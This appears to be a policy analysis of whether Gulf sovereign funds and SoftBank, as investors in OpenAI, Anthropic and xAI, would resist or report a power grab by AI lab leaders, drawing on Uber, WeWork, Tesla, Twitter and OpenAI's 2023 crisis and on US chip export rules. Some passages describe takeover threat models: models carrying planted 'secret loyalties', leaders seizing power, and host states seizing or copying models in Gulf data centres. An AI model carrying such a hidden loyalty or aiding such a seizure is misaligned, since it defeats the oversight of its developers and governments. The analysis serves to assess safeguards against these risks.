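The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, promised investors from allied countries a fast track for investment in advanced technology, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. In May 2025 the Treasury announced that it would begin with a portal where regular investors could supply information about themselves before they had a deal to file. This could shorten a review for MGX, QIA or SoftBank, but it doesn't change what triggers one.

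The same memorandum welcomed passive investment from all countries, so a fund that wants easy approval from Washington has a reason to accept terms that give it very little information.

Washington has sound reasons for these limits. Foreign officials with access to a lab could steal its models or plant a secret loyalty of their own, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also mention. Independent evaluators could examine the models with less risk of this, and according to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to accept them inside the company. A fund could ask to see the evaluators' conclusions without the technical details behind them. Those conclusions would be useful if the evaluators had tested for secret loyalties and the lab's leaders had not restricted the evaluators' access.

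### Lawsuits

Under Delaware law, even a shareholder with almost no votes can inspect certain company records if it can show some credible evidence of wrongdoing. The company has five business days to answer. If it refuses, the shareholder can sue, but the case may take several months. Since 2025, the law has limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes and papers, which are unlikely to record plans for a power grab.

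Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profits, the public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, and MGX owns many times that number, so it could sue. A 2% stake in OpenAI would be worth $25 billion at the November valuation. SoftBank should qualify there, while MGX might need other shareholders to join it.

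Anthropic has also said that groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the terms of the trust. That power could help if the trustees broke those terms, but not if they failed to notice a plot.

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which since 2025 has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the stock, before suing directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would have cost $53 billion at its listing valuation, so if the company has set the minimum at 3%, Humain could not bring such a case alone.

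An ordinary lawsuit against directors can take years, but a court can issue an emergency order within days if a shareholder presents strong evidence of immediate harm. The order might forbid a lab from transferring a model or destroying records. It would help most while a plot was still being prepared, when banks, suppliers and employees would probably obey the court even if the lab's leaders did not. Plotters who expected to control the courts within a week would have less reason to obey.

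Shareholders can also put a proposal to an annual meeting, but founders with a majority of the votes can defeat it. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, the owner of Facebook, which resisted activists' proposals on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject. The activists had identified a real problem, but their proposals had not forced the company to deal with it.

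### Selling and private pressure

An investor that sold its shares would probably attract little attention unless it explained why. A holder of less than 5% of a listed American company doesn't have to announce each sale. Large investment managers covered by American disclosure rules report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so a sale at the start of January might not become public until the middle of May. A public statement would immediately make other investors ask what the fund knew, and it might prompt directors or regulators to investigate. But it would also lower the price of any shares the fund still held, and the lab could sue the fund if it made a false accusation.

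Investors would achieve very little by threatening to withhold money from Anthropic. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and has since raised tens of billions more. Amazon and Google have far more leverage than any financial shareholder, even though their Class N shares don't vote, because Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with each of them on cloud computing and can't quickly move that work elsewhere.

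A fund that wanted to apply private pressure would therefore have to go through people who can remove executives. It could take its concerns about Anthropic to the trustees, or to Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, whom The Standard names as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. A joint approach with other investors would carry more weight than one from Abu Dhabi alone. The announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 round published by GIC (2026) names 24 leading and significant investors. Some of them, such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, are American institutions that few people would suspect of working for a foreign government. But contacting them would spread an unproven accusation among many people, any of whom might warn the plotters.

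At OpenAI, investors would make the equivalent approach to the Foundation's directors. Pressure there can work fast. In 2023, Microsoft, venture capital firms and employees got Altman reinstated in five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But most of the staff wanted him back, and investors trying to remove a chief executive might find the same employees opposing them. At SpaceX, a fund could approach the directors privately, but they would have to act against the man whose votes keep them on the board.

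### A report to a government

CFIUS rules don't stop an investor from reporting a plot, however few shares it holds. If the evidence were convincing, federal investigators could get a search warrant within a day or two, seize records and question employees. They could also look inside the models, which no shareholder has a right to do. If the evidence were weaker, they might take weeks to open an inquiry.

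If the president is helping the plotters, it matters which authority an investor approaches. Federal agencies answer to him, but state attorneys general do not, and most states, including Delaware and California, elect theirs. The attorneys general of those two states made the 2025 agreement with OpenAI and could ask a court to enforce it even if the White House objected. Delaware's attorney general also has some authority over Anthropic, which is a Delaware company, but has no equivalent agreement to enforce. A foreign government would find it awkward to bypass the president and approach a state official, and doing so might damage its relations with Washington. SoftBank or one of the American funds could do it more easily, as an ordinary shareholder with a complaint about a company.

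## What these investors did when a founder's control was contested

Neither SoftBank nor any Gulf fund has yet faced a power grab at a lab. But several of them had money in Uber, WeWork, Tesla or Twitter while someone was fighting to keep or extend his control of the company. What they did then is some guide to how they would treat a lab leader.

### Uber

PIF invested $3.5 billion in the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2016, and its managing director, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, joined the board. The same month, Uber enlarged the board from eight voting directors to 11 and gave Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, the sole right to fill the three new seats, according to Axios' *Scoop*. This made Kalanick harder to remove, and PIF has not explained why it accepted the change.

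A year later, other investors pressed Kalanick to resign. Uber faced sexual harassment complaints, a trade secrets lawsuit from the self-driving car company Waymo, and the exposure of Greyball, a tool it had used to deceive officials trying to catch drivers breaking the law. Bill Gurley of Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had backed Uber since 2011, persuaded four other large shareholders to endorse a letter asking for Kalanick's resignation, as Fortune (2017) reported. Kalanick later told a court that Benchmark had given him hours to sign a resignation letter and threatened a public campaign if he refused. He resigned as chief executive in June 2017. PIF was not one of the five investors, although it had a director on Uber's board.

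Kalanick then appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. In August, Benchmark sued to force him off the board and cancel his right to fill the seats. It said it held 13% of Uber's shares and 20% of the votes, according to Reuters' *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor’s Lawsuit Against Him* (2017). Benchmark argued that it would never have agreed to the extra seats had it known about his misconduct. Kalanick replied that Benchmark had known about all the allegations when it agreed, and had kept supporting him until May 2017. If he was right, Benchmark tolerated the misconduct for about a year and acted only after it became a public scandal.

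SoftBank's money helped to end the fight. SoftBank wanted a large stake in Uber, and the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wanted the deal, so the board tied a set of reforms to it. In October 2017 the directors agreed to enlarge the board again, from 11 seats to 17, with two for SoftBank. They also agreed to give every share one vote, which Reuters (2017) described as a substantial cut in Kalanick's power. Axios' *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick* (2017) reports that he could still return as chief executive or chairman, but only if a majority of the independent directors supported him. The vote was unanimous, so Al-Rumayyan, PIF's representative on the board, went along with the reforms once other investors had forced the issue.

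The SoftBank-led group completed its $9.3 billion purchase of Uber shares in January 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that SoftBank became the largest shareholder, with 15%, and that Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit. Benchmark also lost its own super-voting shares, according to Los Angeles Times' *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group* (2018).

Kalanick had already stepped down as chief executive and voted for the deal, so SoftBank didn't defeat him. He also profited from it. SoftBank's group bought most of its shares from existing holders, and he reportedly sold nearly a third of his for about $1.4 billion. The case is good evidence that an investor can get a founder's powers reduced by making its investment conditional on that. But Uber wanted the money, the founder was willing to settle, and about seven months passed between Gurley's letter and the closing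 of the deal.

### WeWork

SoftBank at first gave Adam Neumann, the co-founder of the office rental company WeWork, more generous terms. SoftBank and its Vision Fund agreed to invest $4.4 billion in 2017, and by late 2018 Masayoshi Son was planning to spend about $16 billion more and take majority ownership. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that PIF and Mubadala, the Vision Fund's largest outside investors, objected. Technology shares were also falling. In January 2019 SoftBank instead invested $2 billion of new money at a valuation of $47 billion, using its own funds rather than the Vision Fund's.

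WeWork is the clearest case of Gulf funds restraining anyone in these disputes. They restrained Son, another investor, rather than Neumann, the founder, who kept his control. They objected to the price and to WeWork's business.

He lost it when WeWork tried to list its shares. The prospectus, published in August 2019, showed a loss of $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion. It also described shares that gave Neumann 20 votes each and buildings that he partly owned and leased to the company. Within weeks, the company's bankers were discussing valuations of less than half the $47 billion. SoftBank pressed WeWork to postpone the listing, then joined other investors and directors in pushing Neumann to step down as chief executive. He agreed on 24 September.

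Neumann still had enough votes to replace the directors, so they needed his consent. They had some leverage because he had borrowed heavily against his shares and WeWork was running out of cash. In October SoftBank offered a rescue package of about $9.5 billion, under which Neumann would give up the chairmanship and his voting control. In return he could sell SoftBank up to $970 million of shares, collect a $185 million consulting fee and borrow about $500 million to repay his bank loans.

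In April 2020 SoftBank backed out of buying the shares, arguing that WeWork had not met the conditions. A committee of WeWork directors sued, and so did Neumann. SoftBank settled in February 2021, agreeing to buy about half as many shares, and Neumann got roughly $500 million for his. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023. The reorganisation cancelled the old shares held by both of SoftBank's Vision Funds, according to SoftBank's *Financial Report 2026* (2026).

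SoftBank helped remove a founder it had supported for two years, but only after the company's accounts were public and most of its paper value was gone. It also had to pay him to give up his votes. A lab leader who expected to control a state might not sell his votes at any price.

### Tesla and Twitter

PIF had bought almost 5% of Tesla by the summer of 2018. On 31 July Al-Rumayyan and colleagues met Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, at the company's factory. They discussed buying out the other shareholders, which would have freed Musk from the scrutiny of public investors. On 7 August Musk announced on Twitter that he was considering a buyout at $420 a share and had "funding secured".

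Musk did not have the funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that his meeting with PIF had lasted less than an hour and that nobody had discussed a price. According to its complaint, PIF had expressed interest in a Tesla factory in the Middle East, so it had both a state's and an investor's reasons for wanting the deal. Text messages released in a shareholder lawsuit show Musk accusing Al-Rumayyan of failing to support him in public. Al-Rumayyan replied that PIF could not approve a deal without enough information.

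Musk dropped the plan on 24 August. In a settlement with the SEC, he gave up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each. In 2023 a jury found him not liable for shareholders' losses. PIF was friendly to Musk's attempt to gain more control, but it would not commit billions on his word and never funded the plan. It did not campaign against him either. In September 2018 it agreed to invest more than $1 billion in Lucid, a rival maker of electric cars, and by the end of 2019 it had sold nearly all its Tesla shares.

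Musk, who had not founded Twitter, offered to buy it on 14 April 2022 for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, whose company Kingdom Holding was one of Twitter's larger shareholders, publicly rejected the offer as too low the same day. Three weeks later he agreed to keep about 35 million shares, worth $1.9 billion at the offer price, and stay on as Musk's partner. A QIA subsidiary committed $375 million to the purchase.

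Musk did not raise his price between the prince's refusal and the prince's agreement to join him. In that time, Twitter's board had accepted the offer, so Musk was likely to win. The prince may simply have preferred a stake in Musk's version of the company to cash. Still, he opposed the change of control while it was in doubt and joined it once it looked probable, much as a cautious government would when deciding whether to join a plot, as described earlier.

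Musk dissolved Twitter's board when the purchase closed in October 2022 and became its only director. Many advertisers left, and by the end of 2023 the fund manager Fidelity had written down its stake by more than two-thirds. The Gulf investors did not publicly turn against Musk. They didn't have the votes to remove him, and he had promised Twitter's investors a quarter of xAI, his new AI company. QIA and Kingdom Holding both bought shares in xAI's December 2024 funding round. A fall in value is therefore not always enough to turn these investors against a founder, especially one who can offer them a share of his next company.

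### OpenAI in November 2023

MGX did not exist when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and SoftBank did not invest in the company until September 2024. The investors who responded were Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, and venture capital firms such as Thrive Capital. Their conduct is still useful evidence because MGX and SoftBank now have similar reasons to protect their own investments in OpenAI.

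On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's parent charity announced that they had fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Investors had no vote to reverse it, and OpenAI had warned them in its founding documents that its mission came before their profits.

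The investors had other ways to put pressure on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, which made it credible that the staff would leave and take most of the company's value with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, so the staff also had a lot of money at stake. Some investors explored suing the board. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

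A law firm hired by the new board later found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about safety or the company's finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The investors may therefore have been right to take his side, but they did so before anyone had investigated. If a future board dismissed a lab leader because it suspected a power grab, it might be unable to publish its evidence, perhaps because it was classified or still incomplete. Investors who saw only a successful executive losing his job and their shares losing value could press for his return and unknowingly help him seize power.

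### The Vision Fund and its Gulf partners

PIF and Mubadala once had some influence over what SoftBank's Son could buy. SoftBank's Vision Fund began with a non-binding memorandum between SoftBank and PIF in October 2016. According to Axios' *SoftBank raises $93 billion for its massive tech fund* (2017), PIF accounted for $45 billion of the fund's $93 billion and SoftBank for $25 billion, part of it in shares of the chip designer Arm. Mubadala committed $15 billion (Fortune, 2017).

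PIF's investment gave it the right to attend meetings about deals and to stay out of those above a certain size, but it had no vote. SoftBank's subsidiaries manage the fund and decide what to buy. PIF's right to stay out of large deals could still be a serious obstacle for Son, because a $16 billion purchase is hard to make when the investor with almost half of the fund's money won't contribute.

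The fund also takes its investors' money as two kinds of equity. Ordinary equity earns a share of the profits, while preferred equity works much like a loan, earning a fixed 7% a year and being paid out first. An investor with mostly preferred equity gains little from a spectacular success, so it would rather the fund avoided big risks. PIF and Mubadala reportedly put in well over half of their money as preferred equity, which may help explain why they were warier of WeWork than Son was.

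SoftBank has been a loyal partner to PIF in return. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Son condemned the killing and cancelled a speech at a PIF conference, but he kept the fund's money and the partnership continued.

These arrangements no longer restrain Son's largest investment, OpenAI. SoftBank holds its OpenAI shares in Vision Fund 2, whose only outside investor is a related party of SoftBank, so PIF and Mubadala's investments in the first fund give them no say over the stake. Son's brother Taizo sits on Vision Fund 2's investment committee, which makes the committee less likely to oppose Son. The outsiders with the most influence over SoftBank's OpenAI investment are now its lenders.

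### SoftBank's stake in OpenAI

In October 2026, SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $10 billion of the $30 billion it had committed in February, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). At the end of September, before that payment, SoftBank valued its holding at $99.6 billion. This is a paper valuation, and nobody could sell a block that large quickly.

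SoftBank gave up other investments to buy its stake in OpenAI. In late 2025 it sold all its shares in Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom and some of its stake in T-Mobile US, raising $10.1 billion, IFR (2026) reported. Son told a Tokyo audience in November 2026 that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because he had already started backing OpenAI. SoftBank therefore has no stake in a rival lab to lose in a power grab by OpenAI's leaders.

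OpenAI is also a SoftBank customer. In August 2026, 17 subsidiaries of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, signed leases with an OpenAI affiliate for about eight gigawatts of planned computing capacity. Each lease has an initial term of 20 years. SoftBank and OpenAI also sell AI tools to Japanese businesses through a joint venture. Singh (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that OpenAI, a single private company, now supports SoftBank's profits, its asset value, its ability to borrow and the demand for its data centres.

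SoftBank has announced no board seat or veto in return for its investment in OpenAI. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2026) describes the new shares as preferred stock that will convert to common stock when OpenAI goes public. At Uber, by contrast, SoftBank got two board seats with its 15% stake, and the deal ended the founder's extra votes.

SoftBank once attached conditions to its OpenAI investment. Under a March 2025 agreement, it could have invested $10 billion less if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year. In October 2025 it amended the agreement so that it could make the full second payment of $22.5 billion whether or not certain conditions were met. OpenAI completed its reorganisation that month, so SoftBank may have given up little by amending the agreement. SoftBank has since completed its latest payments too, so it has no instalment left to withhold. For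 leverage, it would have to rely on OpenAI's need for future funding rounds and data centres.

### How debt changes the choice

SoftBank borrowed much of the money. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge facility, a short-term loan that a borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt. It drew $30 billion and had repaid it by mid-September, partly with new borrowing. That borrowing included an $11.9 billion loan from around 20 banks, according to Huang (2026), *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*.

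Another $10 billion loan is tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares. The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* reports that lenders agreed to it only after SoftBank added a corporate guarantee. Semafor's *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets* (2026) described the stake as collateral, but Observer later reported, in more detail, that SoftBank put up cash and has not pledged the shares. According to Observer, a large fall in the shares' value could still force SoftBank to provide more collateral or repay early.

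An investor in this position has a strong reason to protect OpenAI's value. An investor without debt could wait for the company to recover from a scandal, but SoftBank might have to find $10 billion immediately, just as other lenders were becoming nervous. Lenders are already charging SoftBank more. Business Today's *SoftBank plans $11 billion junk bond sale* (2026) reports that the yield on one of its dollar bonds rose from 6.7% in January 2026 to 8.2% in September. The cost of insuring its debt against default also reached its highest level in years.

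Heavy debt can also have the opposite effect, because a company's shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while its creditors bear part of the losses. Suppose an investor owns assets worth 100 and owes D. It can keep things as they are or accept a gamble with a 30% chance of raising the assets to 250 and a 70% chance of cutting them to 20. On average the gamble leaves assets of 89, so an investor with no debt should refuse. If D is more than 20, however, failure wipes the investor out and its creditors absorb the rest. The gamble then pays if

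0.3 × (250 − D) > 100 − D,

which is true when D is above about 36.

**What the investor's own stake is worth in the illustration, after debt**

| Debt, with assets of 100 | Without the gamble | With the gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84 | 73 |
| 25 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 35 | 65 | 64.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 20 | 51 |

SoftBank is close to the first row. Its loan-to-value ratio, which is its adjusted net debt divided by the value of its holdings, was 15.9% at the end of September. Its policy is to stay below 25% in normal times and 35% in an emergency. If its debt stayed the same, its holdings would have to lose about 55% of their value before the gamble in the example became attractive. Even if OpenAI made up half of the holdings and became worthless while the rest kept their value, the ratio would rise only to about 32%. The rest would probably lose value too, since Arm and the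 data centres also depend on demand for AI. SoftBank also calculates the ratio using its own definition of debt and its own valuation of shares it can't easily sell.

So far the evidence suggests that SoftBank would protect the value of its investments rather than gamble on a power grab. Its debt is moderate by its own measure, it had about $32 billion of cash, investments and unused credit at the end of September, and at Uber and WeWork it supported changes that reduced a founder's power. Son does take enormous commercial risks, such as putting more money into WeWork after its listing failed and selling good investments to buy more of OpenAI. But those were lawful bets that he could explain to lenders, and nothing in his record suggests that he would risk SoftBank on a coup.

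An investor that wants to protect a lab's value may still prefer to keep a plot quiet. If SoftBank reported OpenAI's leaders to the authorities, the news could cut the value of its largest holding, trigger the terms of the $10 billion loan and leave its data centres without their main tenant. SoftBank would therefore have good reason to seek a private solution first, such as appointing a new chief executive and paying the old one generously to leave. Replacing him could stop a plot that depended on him, but it would be much less reliable against a secret loyalty built into the model, which would remain after he left.

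The September 2026 market reaction to OpenAI's delayed listing is a milder example of the same problem. Altman said the company would not list that year while it dealt with safety concerns. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% in a day amid wider calls to slow AI development. SoftBank still paid OpenAI the last $10 billion in October, as it had agreed in February. If its lenders became less patient, SoftBank would find it harder to bear the financial cost of further caution at OpenAI.

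### How far the cases apply to a lab

At Uber and WeWork, investors moved against a founder when he seemed to be endangering the value of their shares. A lab's value could keep rising while its leaders prepared a power grab, so its investors might not get that warning. They would then have little financial reason to question the leaders during the months when doing so could help most.

The Gulf investors also tended to let others act first. PIF left it to Benchmark to confront Kalanick, and Prince Alwaleed accepted Musk's bid for Twitter after its board had. This tendency would be reassuring if another shareholder or the American government were prepared to resist a power grab by lab leaders, but it would help them if no one else resisted.

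These cases are few, and they became famous because the disputes were public. A fund that quietly persuaded a founder to change course would leave no record, so these investors may restrain founders more often than the cases suggest. Much of the detail comes from court papers and anonymous briefings by participants who wanted to protect themselves.

More importantly, every case concerned money or control of a company. Greyball, which Uber used to evade law enforcement, comes closest to an offence against a government. Investors demanded Kalanick's resignation about three months after the press exposed it. A fund that tolerated misleading transport inspectors might well report a coup, which would be far more serious. But PIF had a director at Uber, and no Gulf fund is known to have one at a frontier lab, so a fund deciding whether to report a coup would probably have less information than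 PIF had in 2017.

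## Whether Gulf governments would side with Washington

Gulf rulers can overrule their fund managers, and they depend on the United States for more than investment returns. Their AI projects run on American chips, their armed forces use American weapons, and American forces help protect them from Iran. A ruler who learned of a plot to overthrow the American government would therefore risk the most by offending that government, but if the president were one of the plotters, the greater risk would be offending the president.

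### Access to chips

Until 2025 Washington barred large sales of advanced AI chips to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). That year it let Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The UAE has since obtained much better terms.

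In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, exempted some buyers in the UAE from needing a licence to import chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them as the Emirati government and armed forces, G42, the related company Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic. The rule doesn't limit how many chips they can import. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, although BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

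Washington has kept leverage over G42. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and if they haven't "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain what that involves. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be mostly owned by American investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its permission without restructuring.

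The president's appointees make these decisions. When a company applies to join the list, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS didn't have to consult the public before it issued the July rule, so it could probably tighten the terms as quickly as it relaxed them. Congress would have little say unless it passed a law.

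Saudi Arabia's access is less secure. Washington can revoke Humain's licence for a particular product or user, and Park says it "may be ephemeral". Qatar made its own agreement in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says it covers up to 300,000 chips through 2028. (SI is short for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

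**Chip access and defence status, early December 2026**

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | No licence needed for listed buyers | Licence that Washington can revoke | Export approvals promised through 2028 |
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 approved for G42 in 2025; no limit in the July 2026 rule | Up to 35,000 approved for Humain in 2025 | Up to 300,000 |
| Deliveries | First batch by May 2026, number not given | Some systems running, number not given | None reported |
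| Defence status | Major Defense Partner | Major Non-NATO Ally | Major Non-NATO Ally |

An advanced AI chip needs roughly two to three kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 35,000 chips would use 70 to 105 megawatts, at most about half of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. Qatar's 300,000 chips would use 600 to 900 megawatts.

Deliveries are harder to count than approvals. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain is already running systems built on Nvidia and AMD chips. Neither announcement included a number.

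The security conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. Before the first exports to the UAE, Washington required security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of controls on how the technology is deployed. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. Qatar accepted requirements on physical and remote access and has to check who the customers are.

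National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule on renting out computing power that BIS added in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a company based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The rule can also cover chips already installed, if a data centre later starts renting them to such a company.

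These conditions would do little to stop an American lab leader. OpenAI is an approved user in the UAE, so its executives could run almost anything there without breaking the chip rules. The November rule also repealed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce that control. Other laws might still prevent a lab from moving its best model to Abu Dhabi.

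### Weapons, protection and the war with Iran

The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, a status that only India shares. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Major Non-NATO Allies. These titles make arms sales and military cooperation easier, but they don't oblige the United States to defend anyone. In October 2025 Trump also signed an executive order under which the United States would treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. He or a successor could revoke it with a signature. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, which gives it a second protector, though Pakistan can't replace American missile defences.

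The Iran war tied the UAE more closely to Washington. Emirati officials at first lobbied against starting the war, according to Hindustan Times, but the UAE changed course after bearing the brunt of Iran's retaliatory drone attacks. It carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The newspaper presents the July chip rule as a reward for this, and BIS mentions the UAE's part in the war in explaining the rule.

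Missile interceptors are probably what the Gulf states need most urgently from America. An air defence battery that has fired its missiles needs more before the next attack, whereas a data centre can run for years on the chips it has.

Hosting American data centres has made the Gulf states need American protection more. In March 2026 strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre sites in the UAE. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit an Amazon site in Bahrain because the site provided intelligence to the American military. The Gulf states are therefore asking Washington to help defend data centres that Iran attacks partly because they are American.

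Gulf states have kept building data centres. The Middle East has about one gigawatt of capacity, with another 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by EnterpriseAM. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped". However, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single large campus with smaller, hardened sites. Both accounts could be right if the new plan applies only to later phases.

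The war may have hurt Saudi Arabia's AI plans more. The state oil company Aramco paid $2.6 billion for 49% of Humain and PIF kept 51%, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted there, says the deal may mean that Saudi Arabia is putting its energy, finance and technology behind one company, or that Humain is struggling to attract private money. He adds that the war has lengthened the wait for profits. If Humain is short of private money, it needs American customers as well as American chips.

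Japan depends on the United States at least as heavily as the Gulf states do, but a treaty has committed the United States to defending it since 1960, and tens of thousands of American troops are based there. In November 2026 Japan, the UAE and Qatar were among the countries at the signing of an American-led declaration on protecting AI technology from theft and hostile actors. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) doesn't name Saudi Arabia among them. The Japanese government doesn't directly control SoftBank the way Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42. But SoftBank's largest investment and many of its planned data centres are in America, where courts and regulators can act on them without Japan's help.

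### Compute on Gulf soil

The largest project is the Abu Dhabi campus, which Trump and the UAE's president launched in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full size, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). Humain's projects are smaller and more scattered. One is an 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI in November 2025.

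**Main computing projects in the Gulf**

| Project | Planned | Running | Who builds and owns the site | Who operates the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW almost finished | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | Up to 4 GW more | None reported | Consortium led by G42 | Not settled publicly |
| Humain | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 | Several systems, capacity not given | Humain, with outside funds | Mostly Humain, for its customers |
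| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | None reported | American companies and QAI | American companies and QAI |

Public reports don't make clear who will own the chips at Stargate UAE. At Humain, a separate fund may finance some of the chips, so the company may not own all the chips it uses.

Washington's strongest hold over these sites is future supply. It can block new chip shipments, let G42's permission expire, and order OpenAI or Oracle to withdraw. It has much less power over machines already in the Gulf. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and the host state controls the land and the electricity. After a complete break with Washington, the installed chips would keep working while spare parts, repairs and software support ran out. A host could probably keep using them for a year or more, though they would fall further behind the newest American machines.

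The host can therefore offer a lab leader computing power in data centres that American police can't enter and switch off. It could also seize that computing power for itself. Dario Amodei raised this danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies such as his own.

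The UAE and Saudi Arabia fit the third group, since they have no frontier lab but host data centres for companies that do. Amodei writes that such governments "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI running there for their own ends. He worries less about them than about China, because they could run a frontier model in those data centres but not develop a better one.

The ranking lists these governments and the AI companies separately. According to Amodei, AI companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A Gulf monarchy has both but lacks a frontier model, so a pact between the two would be more dangerous than either acting alone. Amodei isn't neutral, since his company competes with OpenAI, which has the Abu Dhabi site. But he raised the problem even though his own company has Gulf shareholders.

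A government might gain little by seizing a data centre. If OpenAI had a few minutes' warning, it could delete its models, and encryption might make any remaining copy useless. The government would also lose its supply of new chips. But Marks notes that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, so a patient government might copy a model without openly seizing anything.

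Supporters argue that the projects bind the Gulf to America. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies. In a report that Hancock quotes, he also called the Gulf's money and speed an "external accelerator" for American AI. Al Otaiba says the UAE is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging. On this view, a government that has staked its economic future on American suppliers would be foolish to steal from them.

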